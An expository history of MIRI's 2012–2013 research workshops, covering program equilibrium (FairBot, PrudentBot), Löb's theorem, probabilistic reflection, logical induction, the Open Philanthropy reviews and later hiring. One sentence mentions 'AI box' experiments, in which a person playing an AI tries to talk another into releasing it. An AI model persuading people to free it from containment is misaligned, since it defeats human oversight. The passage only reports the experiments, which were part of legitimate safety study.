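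Vladimir Slepnev, who was not at the April workshop, had proved the result about FairBot in an unpublished draft that Barasz and colleagues credit. The April group built on LaVictoire's earlier work to develop a general theory of programs that decide what to do based on what they can prove about their opponents. Two coauthors wrote software to check the results.

FairBot has one weakness. When it meets CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, it cooperates and gets 2 points when it could have had 3. PrudentBot fixes this with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

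- its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and collects 3 points. FairBot passes, because it will never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. To confirm this, PrudentBot must run the second test with an added axiom that arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent arithmetic would prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. The next table gives the score of the program on the left against each opponent.

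| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against all four. Barasz and colleagues also proved that it needs a test of this kind. Any program in their class that judges opponents only by how they treat it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because once it has proved that both will cooperate with it, it cannot tell them apart.

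Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of a trusting opponent, which may seem unpleasant, with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus has "cooperated" in that it could in principle have mutated into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to return the favour by infecting friends.

PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot and rewards programs that DefectBot can exploit. Barasz and colleagues left open whether a program of this kind could be optimal in any useful sense, and what happens with three or more players.

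The practical limits are severe, because each player must be able to read the other's real source code, with no possibility of deception, and have enough time for what may be an extremely long search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues said that their theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible, and that applying them to people, companies or governments would not be straightforward. They expected a program that checks only proofs up to some length to behave the same way if the limit is high enough. Critch, a workshop guest in 2013, later worked out a version of Löb's theorem for such programs and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

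### Decision theory in September 2013

An opponent who reads your code can predict what you will do, as in Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, a very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take both or just the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Taking both therefore seems to gain you $1,000, but people who take both usually get only $1,000. Philosophers' attempts to solve this problem, including a book by Gary Drescher, had inspired the work on cooperating programs.

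Drescher and Slepnev came to the September workshop, along with Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory. According to MIRI's summary, the group extended the work on cooperation, made "some progress" on formalising Dai's theory, and invented new toy problems, including the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. The visiting fellows had been trying to formalise the same theory in early 2011. The September group had much more relevant expertise, but their week does not seem to have led directly to a paper like the one from April. Decision theory was probably a harder subject for a short workshop, since the group was still deciding which problems to work on.

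### Will real AI systems use proofs?

Many people doubted that these results would apply to real machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argued in 2014 that AI had recently succeeded because researchers had moved from logic to statistical learning. A machine that doesn't act on proofs doesn't need to prove that its successor's proofs are correct.

Jacob Steinhardt pressed a related objection in a long argument with Fallenstein on LessWrong. He pointed out that engineers already verify complicated programs. They might, for instance, divide a program's possible states into a finite number of groups, list every possible move from one group to another, and check that none leads to trouble. This doesn't work for every program, but an AI could choose modifications that are easy to check. Steinhardt wanted a concrete example where Löb's theorem would be an obstacle. He said that MIRI hadn't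 given him one, and that everything he knew from working on AI and verification suggested that the theorem wouldn't be an obstacle.

Fallenstein replied that these methods depend on examining a particular program in detail. The first machine in a long series can't do this for the millionth, which much cleverer machines will have designed on principles the first doesn't understand. It needs a general argument that each machine builds only safe machines because a safe machine built it, and Löb's theorem causes trouble for that argument. Fallenstein also doubted that ordinary careful reasoning would be reliable enough. For illustration, if a machine made a billion changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake, it would make about a thousand serious mistakes on average. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that might do better.

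Fallenstein couldn't give Steinhardt an example of a realistic AI that runs into the obstacle, and said this was because nobody could yet write down a realistic AI of any kind. Steinhardt thought that some form of reasoning probably exists that is closer to human thought than to logic, isn't limited by Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely.

Another reader described a robot that bakes cakes in a box, next to a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. The reader asked whether this module would block the robot from replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It surely wouldn't have to, since it can check a sorting routine in detail. A plan to replace the module itself with a cleverer one is harder for it to evaluate.

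Another critic argued that evolution had produced people who can think about their own thinking without getting stuck on Löb's theorem, so ordinary AI research would probably produce machines that can too. A researcher working on the obstacle answered that, by the same argument, early logicians needn't have bothered formalising logic, since people could already reason without it. Like Yudkowsky, he valued the obstacle as a precise example, in this case of how existing theories fail when an agent reasons about itself. He illustrated this with an agent offered $10 to kill itself. If it can't trust its own future decisions, it has no good way to see why it should refuse.

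He also said that replacing proofs with probabilities weakened the impossibility results, but that nobody had yet shown that a probabilistic agent could trust its successors. Christiano had begun working on a probabilistic approach to the obstacle at the first workshop.

The critics were right about how people would build AI, since the leading systems still come from statistical learning. As a result, the theorems don't describe any system people use, and someone has to find out which parts of the problem remain when an agent reasons with probabilities. None of this refutes Fallenstein's argument, which was about how sure a machine must be before it rewrites itself many times. But MIRI had a stronger case for studying agents that reason about themselves than for using proofs to study them.

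### Later uses of the results

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein made this research a standing part of MIRI's technical program and called it Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The problem is how an agent can have good reason to trust a smarter agent whose actions it can't predict.

The most direct continuation of this work is *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, a former workshop guest, with Hsia and Rapoport. It starts from Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. If the results hold up, they supply part of what was missing in 2013 and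 answer the objection about proofs better than the original theorems could. One reader, commenting on Demski's 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, questioned whether the obstacle should come first and suggested keeping the top level of an AI's learning process fixed and letting only the levels below it improve, which might make safety easier to prove.

Other researchers have used the results in their own work. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if the agents they describe can refer to their own beliefs, and proposes two replacements. It cites both papers from the April workshop. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) studies AI agents that choose a policy based on the other agents' policies, and its appendix uses Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate.

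*The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) returns to the question of how to check a change that an agent proposes to make to itself. It builds its examples with Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets programs refer to their own code, and lists the Löbian obstacle and tiling agents as related work. It also argues that self-reference can defeat any check, however well designed, unless the computation is restricted, for example by allowing only a finite set of proposals.

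## Workshop results on probabilities for mathematical statements

Paul Christiano came to the first workshop, in November 2012, with an idea for a system that could describe its own beliefs accurately if those beliefs were probabilities. Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from trusting its own proofs in general, but an agent that is slightly uncertain might be able to trust its own reasoning more. Christiano worked on the idea with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász that week, and later workshops developed it, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

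### A sentence about its own probability

The logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language strong enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Defining truth requires resources from outside the language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*. To see why, suppose the language did have a predicate True, with True(φ) holding exactly when φ does. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* equivalent to "True(*L*) does not hold". *L* would then hold exactly when it didn't, which is a formal version of the liar paradox.

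Philosophers usually respond by either defining truth for one language inside a richer one or accepting that sentences like *L* are neither true nor false. Christiano and his coauthors were dissatisfied with the second response. In a passage that MIRI quoted in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they wrote that the language can't test whether a given sentence is undefined, and that many useful statements about the language itself become undefined along with the paradoxes. They instead gave every sentence a probability.

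The probabilities have to be coherent. A model of the language is a possible world in which each sentence is either true or false. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be divided among the models so that each sentence's probability is the total weight of the models where it is true. Contradictions then get probability 0, and anything that logic alone can prove gets 1.

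Write *P*(φ) for the probability that the system gives φ, and Pr for a symbol inside the language that is supposed to stand for *P*. Christiano's reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

> If *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*(*a* < Pr(φ) < *b*) = 1.

Whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does. Let *H* be the sentence "Pr(*H*) < ½", which means "my probability is below one half".

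1. Suppose *P*(*H*) is greater than ½. By the principle, the system is certain that Pr(*H*) is greater than ½. It is therefore certain that *H* is false, so *P*(*H*) is 0, which is not greater than ½.
2. Suppose *P*(*H*) is less than ½. The system is then certain that Pr(*H*) is less than ½, which is just what *H* amounts to. So *P*(*H*) is 1, which is not less than ½.
3. The only value left is exactly ½.

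The system can't be certain of this exact value. If it were certain that Pr(*H*) = ½, it would be certain that *H* is false, and *P*(*H*) would be 0. But it can be certain that the value is within any interval around ½, however narrow, such as 0.4999 to 0.5001. It gives a probability of ½ to the value being below ½ by less than any positive fraction. A stricter principle that required certainty about exact values would be contradictory, for much the same reason that a truth predicate is.

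MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. It does not contradict the theorem, because *P* is not a truth predicate and a probability of ½ does not settle whether *H* is true. The result lets the system describe the probabilities it assigns to sentences, including paradoxical ones, with an error too small to measure.

### Why such an assignment exists

Christiano and his coauthors still had to show that at least one assignment satisfies the principle. They used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a rule matches some object to itself. The proof starts with a consistent theory *T* and the set *A* of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything *T* proves.

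Each assignment *P* in *A* is matched with the set of all members of *A* that give probability 1 to "*a* < Pr(φ) < *b*" whenever *P*(φ) lies between *a* and *b*. If some *P* belongs to its own set, it gives probability 1 to these true statements about its own probabilities, which is the reflection principle.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a *P* if the sets satisfy a few conditions:

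- *A* is not empty, and neither is any of the collections. *T* puts no conditions on the new symbol Pr, so one can take a model of *T* and let Pr stand for whichever *P* one likes.
- Averaging two members of *A*, or two members of one collection, gives another member of the same set.
- *A* is compact, which means roughly that a search through it can't run off the edge.
- If a series of assignments approaches *P*, and a second series, each of whose members is right about the corresponding member of the first, approaches *Q*, then *Q* is right about *P*.

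The principle needs strict inequalities because of the last condition. If *P*(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then assignments close enough to *P* also give φ a value strictly between *a* and *b*. If the principle allowed *P*(φ) to equal *a*, nearby assignments might all give φ values slightly below *a*, and the argument would fail.

The proof shows that a suitable *P* exists but gives no algorithm for finding it. If *T* includes arithmetic, no program can compute such a *P* to arbitrary accuracy. With such a program, one could go through all the sentences in order and add either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that the program confirmed had positive probability together with the earlier choices. This would generate a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic by machine, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

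The proof also doesn't fully remove the Löbian obstacle. The system satisfies the reflection principle but can't be certain that it does. If it were certain of both the principle and its own coherence, it could repeat the argument about *H* and become certain that Pr(*H*) is exactly ½, which is impossible. This is a serious gap because an agent that wants to build a successor with similar beliefs needs some general reason to trust those beliefs. In its first announcement, MIRI wrote only that a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem and that nobody had explored this yet. The April 2013 group found an improved version of the principle, which MIRI still describes as being written up.

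### Did MIRI oversell the result?

In a LessWrong post, *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, Muehlhauser asked why nobody had described this kind of probabilistic reflection until 2013, although the ideas behind it went back to the 1940s. His other examples included I. J. Good's 1959 idea of an "intelligence explosion", which he said no professional philosopher analysed until 2010. He concluded that theorists often miss easy discoveries for decades, and that MIRI was finding many of them.

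Jacob Steinhardt thought Muehlhauser was wrong. In his own research, almost every promising idea he had turned out to have been explored already. He usually made progress only when a problem needed several tools that few people knew, and one of his papers combined three. He found Christiano's result interesting but wrote that MIRI kept bringing it up and had "oversold" it. He suspected that MIRI thought discoveries were easy because it misunderstood the context of its own research. He also thought it strange to start work on AI with Gödel's and Löb's theorems when human reasoning seems so far from running into either.

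Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's importance, but still thought Steinhardt had missed the point. He wrote that nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that people's ability to reason this way doesn't explain how it works. He considered his own work plausibly, but not obviously, a significant contribution.

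Muehlhauser said that he cited the result because it was among the most important from the first few workshops, and that he couldn't yet tell whether it was a breakthrough in logic. Someone pointed out that he had just listed it alongside the intelligence explosion.

The charge of overselling seems fair about the publicity. In its first announcement, MIRI also claimed a version of set theory in which any condition defines a set, which leads to contradictions in ordinary logic. It called a paper on this "forthcoming" in March 2013, but Yudkowsky warned at about the same time that this part could easily fail, and MIRI doesn't list it among the results of the later workshops. Steinhardt's case against the research itself is weaker. Christiano was asking for a theory of how a machine can predict its own behaviour, and Steinhardt didn't offer one, though an engineer may be able to build such a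 machine without it. Steinhardt did say that he found uncertainty about logical statements very interesting and spent much of his time on such problems. He wanted people who worked on it to know the existing literature or have experience with concrete cases, preferably both.

In the same discussion, Muehlhauser wrote that the hard part of MIRI's decision theory work was presenting the results in a way that appealed to philosophers, a specialised skill that MIRI had not focused on when hiring. MIRI had tried to pay a philosopher with two prize-winning papers in decision theory $20,000 to do this, but she found it too much work. The workshops selected people who could prove things, and MIRI had nobody to spare who could explain the proofs to the academics it wanted to reach.

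### Demski's prior and the July 2013 theorem

Christiano's principle constrains how a system describes its own probabilities but leaves open what most of them should be. Abram Demski had already worked on that question before he came to the July 2013 workshop. He wanted a prior, a set of probabilities to start from before seeing any evidence, that covers mathematical statements. In outline, his method builds a random theory:

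1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Add it to the theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A program can estimate this by building many such theories and spending a limited time searching each for contradictions. Its estimates approach the true values as it gets more time, though it can never determine how close they are. For example, a program with the rules of arithmetic may have too little time to find the trillionth prime number. If it has found that even numbers above 2 aren't prime, it can still rule out a last digit of 4 and divide the probability among the remaining digits.

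The method has a weakness, which Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of induction, and Demski's prior treats them as independent, so it assigns zero probability to all of them being true. Similarly, if each of a hundred independent guesses has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about one in 38,000. A reasoner can't update on something it assigns zero probability, so it can't start with this prior and then learn that the axioms of arithmetic hold.

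The July group asked whether a prior of this general kind could learn mathematical laws from examples, as scientists learn laws of nature. One such law is "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". A computer can check any single case, but no finite number of cases proves it. Logicians call these Π₁ statements. Π₂ statements are one level more complex and have the form "for every *m* there is an *n* such that ...", followed by a condition that a computer can check, as in "for every *m* there is a pair of primes greater than *m* that differ by two".

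Ideally, a prior's probability for every true Π₁ statement would approach 1 as the examples accumulate. But Will Sawin proved that if a program can approximate a coherent probability assignment, and the assignment gives probability 1 to all true Π₁ statements, then it gives probability 0 to some true Π₂ statement.

The theorem has a short proof by self-reference. Let *P*₁(φ), *P*₂(φ) and so on be the program's successive estimates, which approach *P*(φ). Let *G* be the sentence "for every *m* there is an *n* greater than *m* with *P*ₙ(*G*) < 1/*m*". Roughly, *G* is true if the estimates for *G* repeatedly come close to zero.

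Suppose *P*(*G*) is greater than zero. The estimates must then eventually stay above some positive number, so for some large enough *m* it is true that "*P*ₙ(*G*) is at least 1/*m* for every *n* greater than *m*". This is a true Π₁ statement, so it has probability 1. But it contradicts *G*, so *P*(*G*) must be zero, contrary to the assumption. The estimates for *G* therefore approach zero, which makes *G* true even though the system assigns it probability zero.

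A reasoner that learns every law of the simpler kind will therefore reject some truth of the more complex kind so firmly that no evidence could persuade it otherwise. To avoid this, a reasoner must stay slightly unsure of some true laws, violate coherence, or have probabilities that no program can approach.

### Reasoners that don't know every theorem

Participants at the Oxford workshop in November 2013 returned to priors over logical statements, and the December group in Berkeley developed some of their results. Jeremy Hahn of Harvard, a member of the December group, wrote one of the short reports that followed, on the problem of learning laws from examples with such priors.

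The Oxford group also discussed logical omniscience, a difficulty with coherence. Every theorem of logic is true in every model, so a coherent assignment must give it probability 1, even if nobody ever finds the proof. A coherent reasoner that accepts the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every digit of π. A person who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit would sensibly give each possible value a 10 per cent chance, but this assignment isn't coherent. The study of logical uncertainty concerns the rules that such a person, or a machine with limited time, should follow instead.

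Christiano's technical report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences and updating them on observations. He was a student at Berkeley and a MIRI research associate when MIRI announced the report in June 2014 (*New report*, 2014). The main technical difficulty was to relax the consistency requirement enough for a reasoner with limited time, while still allowing it to draw useful conclusions and learn correctly from evidence. The November 2012 result, by contrast, was an assignment of probabilities that no machine could calculate.

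MIRI's researchers later split the problem into two parts, which *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes. The first is respecting the logical relations between claims. If *A* implies *B*, for example, *B* should be at least as probable as *A*. The second is recognising patterns. If a reasoner can't tell whether a claim is true but knows that 90 per cent of similar claims have been, it should give the claim a probability of about 90 per cent. One difficulty is deciding which claims are similar.

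In 2016, *Inductive Coherence* dealt with the part about logical relations, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* dealt with the part about patterns. According to Soares, neither algorithm was very interesting on its own. Surprisingly, the simplest methods for the two tasks appeared to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

### Logical induction

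MIRI's researchers released the theory of logical induction in September 2016. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the theory, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent. Traders look for mistakes in the prices. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy and limited possible losses makes unlimited profits over time. An efficient strategy is, roughly, one that a computer can carry out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days traded.

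Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing sentences of the form "this digit of π is a 5" at 20 cents, though only one digit in ten is a 5. A trader could sell one share for each new digit and make an average of 10 cents on each. His profits would grow without limit, so a reasoner that satisfies the criterion must eventually lower its prices to about 10 cents, unless it has found a fast way to calculate the digits. The criterion resembles an older argument for the laws of probability, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. The older argument applies to any such set of bets, however hard it is to find, but logical induction considers only those that an efficient trader could find, so the reasoner need not know difficult theorems until it has had time to work them out.

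The theory can also handle sentences like *H*, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price of this sentence were 40 cents, it would be true, and a trader could buy it and collect $1. If the price were 60 cents, it would be false, and the trader could profit by selling it. As the days pass, the prices of such sentences must therefore approach 50 cents, the value Christiano's principle gives.

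Sawin's theorem also applies to logical inductors, because their prices approach a coherent assignment. In the limit, a logical inductor gives a positive probability to every statement its axioms don't disprove, so no true Π₂ statement gets zero. The theorem then implies that it can't become certain of every true Π₁ statement, and Garrabrant and his coauthors chose to accept this slight uncertainty.

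The guarantees describe what happens eventually and give a user little idea of how long to wait. The algorithm is also far too slow for any problem of practical interest. Soares wrote that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. He counted an extremely slow method as progress because earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all and still didn't explain how to reason about mathematical conjectures.

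At least two of the five authors, Andrew Critch and Nate Soares, had been guests at the 2013 workshops. Garrabrant had not, but MIRI lists him, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, at an introductory workshop in May 2015. The best-known result of the work that began with Christiano's idea in 2012 thus came partly from someone who arrived after the original series had ended, but through the same kind of event.

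### Later papers by guests at the Oxford workshop

Three other people who attended the Oxford workshop later published on related problems. Catrin Campbell-Moore, a philosopher from Munich, published *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* in 2015. She left some statements undefined, an approach that Christiano and his coauthors had found unsatisfying. Her theory may determine only that a sentence's probability lies somewhere from 0 to 1. Her bibliography lists the draft by Christiano and his coauthors as consulted on 10 June 2013, five months before the workshop, so the draft probably did more than the week in Oxford to connect her research with MIRI's.

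Campbell-Moore continued with the subject in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (2018), written with Horsten and Leitgeb. The paper starts from a theory in which guesses about which sentences are true are repeatedly revised. The liar sentence switches between true and false at every revision, or almost every revision. The paper gives each sentence a probability based on how often it comes out true, and shows how to make the probability of a sentence equal the probability that the sentence is true. This answered a question that Leitgeb had left open.

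Jan Leike, from Freiburg, worked with Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein on a problem in game theory. A player who learns by updating on evidence can learn to predict an opponent only if he gives the opponent's real strategy some probability from the start. It is hard to find a large set of strategies for which every player can do this, because the players' strategies depend on their predictions of each other. Their 2016 paper solved the problem with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had described the year before. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "will this program output 1 with a probability above ½?", even about programs that consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly ½, it may answer at random. A program that consults the oracle about itself and does the opposite of the answer will therefore output 1 exactly half the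 time. This adapts to games the same trick that allowed the system to handle *H*.

Ramana Kumar, from Cambridge, worked on software that checks proofs. In 2015 he and Fallenstein published *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which belongs more to the work on Löb's theorem than to probability. HOL is a logic that several proof-checking programs use. Kumar and Fallenstein built a version of HOL inside itself and showed how a proof about the inner copy could establish a fact in the outer one. Each level of trust requires another assumption that very large infinite sets exist, so a program could approve a successor that approves another, for as many levels as the initial assumptions allow. They also implemented Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle.

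### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, asked eight outside experts and four of its own technical advisers to assess three recent MIRI papers to help it decide whether to fund MIRI. It published their opinions in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The papers were Fallenstein and Kumar's and the two on logical uncertainty that preceded logical induction. All three came out after the last of the seven workshops, so the reviewers were judging the research program MIRI built afterwards, not the results of 2012 to 2014. Only Fallenstein and Kumar's paper relied heavily on an idea that workshop guests had worked on in 2013.

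That paper got the best reviews. The outside expert called it an important milestone towards analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves, and found it exceptionally well written. The expert estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project at once. If that is right, a workshop that brought Fallenstein together with one of them was an efficient way to find a collaborator, unless the two had already met. The main complaint was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a real program that updates itself. Soares wrote that Kumar was leading a follow-up project with money from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, but that HOL's many rough edges were slowing the work.

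Open Philanthropy's advisers were less sure that any of this would make AI safer. One rated the paper about as promising as other proposals for safety research, and shared Christiano's doubt that the difficulties of proof-based agents would affect practical AI systems. The other thought it the most impressive of the MIRI papers they knew, but still less promising than usual as safety research, because real agents would probably rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped.

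The papers on logical uncertainty got worse reviews. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, who was enthusiastic about the general subject, had looked at a few other MIRI papers and thought these "smart guys" had no real feeling for computer science. Another was "not extremely impressed". One outside reviewer of the paper on patterns found errors in its proofs and suspected they could be fixed with considerable effort. A second reviewer thought it added very little to what was already known, and an internal adviser wondered whether its complicated proof was due to unfamiliarity with the existing literature. Steinhardt had made much the same complaint three years earlier.

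Soares accepted much of this criticism, agreeing that the proofs had been "a bit lax" and that neither paper was compelling by itself. Taylor had posted clarifications of the proofs. Soares also pointed to logical induction, which was about to appear and which the reviewers had not seen. His reply is partly convincing, because the two weak papers did quickly lead to a much stronger theory. The review was therefore badly timed for judging this line of research.

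Soares wrote that the poor fit with computer science was deliberate. He said MIRI expected to make more difference on questions that don't suit the established methods, and that its best results had come from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". An adviser had suggested working on problems like the overconfidence of a popular learning algorithm, which researchers had recently found a way to correct. Soares replied that this work was valuable but that plenty of machine learning researchers could already do it.

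He and the advisers agreed that people would probably build the first machines more intelligent than themselves without a good theory of how the machines reason. He thought that aligning such machines would be very hard without that theory, and that basic research could change which kind of machine came first. The advisers seemed to him more optimistic about alignment without the theory and more doubtful that research could change which kind came first. The review could not settle either question, since both depend on how people will build AI and very little on the quality of three papers.

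Before the reviews began, Yudkowsky had written in an email that most progress in AI safety consists in stating problems clearly enough for other people to see that they are unsolved. Soares published the email with his response. Yudkowsky thought a difficult proof was usually a sign that MIRI was still confused, and he expected the techniques that eventually work to have simple cores. By that standard, reviewers who judged the papers by the difficulty and novelty of their theorems were using the wrong criteria. But outsiders can hardly apply his standard, because they would need to know which problems will matter. Open Philanthropy made the grant, and MIRI announced it that September.

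## Which participants the institute hired

By the end of 2017, at least six of the 34 guests at the research workshops had taken research jobs at MIRI, but there is no clear case of a visiting fellow doing so. The institute did recruit several of its managers from among its interns and the people around the house.

### Who joined the staff from the house

In February 2011, a month before the fellows program closed, Salamon, Shulman, de Blanc and Rayhawk were working on papers and Murray was running the program, according to Karnofsky. Salamon, Shulman and Rayhawk already had ties to the institute before the LessWrong readers moved into the Santa Clara house in summer 2009. Shulman had taken part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, in August 2005, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research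 Institute*. Salamon was travelling with Rayhawk when she recruited Mike Blume in Santa Barbara, before summer 2009. There is no public list of the 2008 interns, so any of the three could have been one.

De Blanc and Murray, like Rayhawk, received a stipend on top of the room and board that fellows got. So they may have been fellows whom the institute decided to keep, but it isn't clear how they first came to the institute.

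The managers' paths are easier to follow. Amy Willey started as an intern in September 2009 and discovered the theft in November. The institute made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April. By 2011 she earned about $50,000 a year, compared with Salamon's $36,000. Luke Muehlhauser started as an intern in April 2011. One of his first projects was the institute's strategic plan. He spent more than a hundred hours on it and met every member of staff. He then spent two months as a researcher before becoming executive director in November. Louie Helm, who had looked after some of the computers in the house in 2010, was helping to organise the research workshops by 2013.

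These three careers make sense given how people spent their time there. When an intern notices missing money or gets the whole staff to agree on a plan, colleagues can see, without setting a test, that he or she can manage things.

The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* calls the fellows program a key method of recruiting future researchers. But none of the six workshop guests MIRI later hired is among the fellows whose names are known. A lack of money does not fully explain this, since the staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they liked to keep a small surplus, partly for "great people that we might run into and want to hire."

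### Nate Soares

Soares was working at Google and posting on LessWrong when he took an interest in MIRI's research. MIRI had published a list of courses for people who wanted to contribute, and he worked through much of it before the December 2013 workshop. That month he also posted his guide to the tiling agents paper. MIRI later wrote that at the workshop he showed he could contribute in several ways, including by writing.

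Soares described what followed in *Taking the reins at MIRI*, which he posted on LessWrong as So8res (2015). MIRI offered him a job soon after the workshop. MIRI (2014) announced his appointment in a post about new team members on 13 March 2014, about three months after his first workshop. By then he and Fallenstein were already writing several papers together.

In a little over a year as a research fellow, he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as the main author. Six were for MIRI's technical agenda, an account of its open problems that it prepared for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. He also attended five other conferences. He had taught himself from MIRI's course list, and he put together a new research guide for students.

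Muehlhauser announced in May 2015 that he was leaving for Open Philanthropy, and Soares took over as executive director at the start of June, less than eighteen months after his first workshop. Soares had led a robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two", but had never held a professional leadership job. Like Muehlhauser, he started as an outsider and became executive director very quickly.

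MIRI could judge Soares on more than one week's work, because he had taught himself the material and published a long explanation of its hardest paper. The week alone would have been a weak basis for hiring a researcher, and it was well short of the hundred hours Steinhardt had recommended.

### The other workshop hires

MIRI announced Fallenstein's hiring in the same post as Soares's. Fallenstein had attended four workshops, and MIRI mentioned the work on cooperating programs and on parametric polymorphism. The table lists all six hires and how many workshops in the original series each attended before joining.

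| Person | First workshop | Background at the time | Workshops before joining | Joined MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013 | University of Vienna, then Bristol | 4 | Announced March 2014 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Google | 1 | Announced March 2014 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | University of Wisconsin | 3 | March 2015 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | Stanford | 1 | August 2015 |
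| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | University of California, Berkeley | 2 | Second half of 2015 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | 1 | Between November 2016 and November 2017 |

Four of the six came from the April 2013 workshop. It had only eight newcomers, and MIRI hired half of them within three years. The September, November and December 2013 workshops brought in 20 new people, of whom only Soares joined the research staff. Fallenstein and LaVictoire had both started work on the problems before they arrived, so the early guests were not a random sample of mathematicians.

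By September 2013 LaVictoire had left Wisconsin for Quixey, a software company, and he was still there in May 2014. MIRI hired him as a research fellow in March 2015 (MIRI, *An Astounding Year*, 2015). That spring he wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for readers who had never heard of it, and the welcome post for MIRI's new research forum. In 2013 MIRI had been short of people who could explain its results to outsiders.

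Taylor attended only one of the seven workshops and joined more than two years later. By October 2016 she was leading a new research program on machine learning, and MIRI was dividing its research time between that program and its older agenda. Critch's starting date is less certain. He can't have started by June 2015, when MIRI had three researchers and expected Taylor to be the fourth, but MIRI's December newsletter described him as one of its researchers.

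Demski took the longest to join. He co-wrote *Inductive Coherence*, which MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists, and attended an introductory workshop in June 2015. By October 2016 he had agreed to join. The participant list for a workshop that November still shows him at the University of Southern California, but a year later he appears as a member of MIRI. MIRI's lists only roughly show when people joined, since the one for May 2014 still has Soares at Google and Fallenstein at Bristol, two months after MIRI announced it was hiring them.

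According to MIRI's *2014 in review*, it had one full-time technical researcher at the beginning of 2014 and four by the time of the review. The three additions were almost certainly Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire. In answers to questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI (2016) named six researchers it had added in 2014 and 2015: Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant had come to an introductory workshop in 2015, so all six had been workshop guests before joining MIRI. The list leaves out Robby Bensinger and Katja Grace, who were appointed part-time in March 2014. Bensinger was to work with Yudkowsky on describing open problems, and Grace was to study forecasting. Neither had attended any of the seven workshops.

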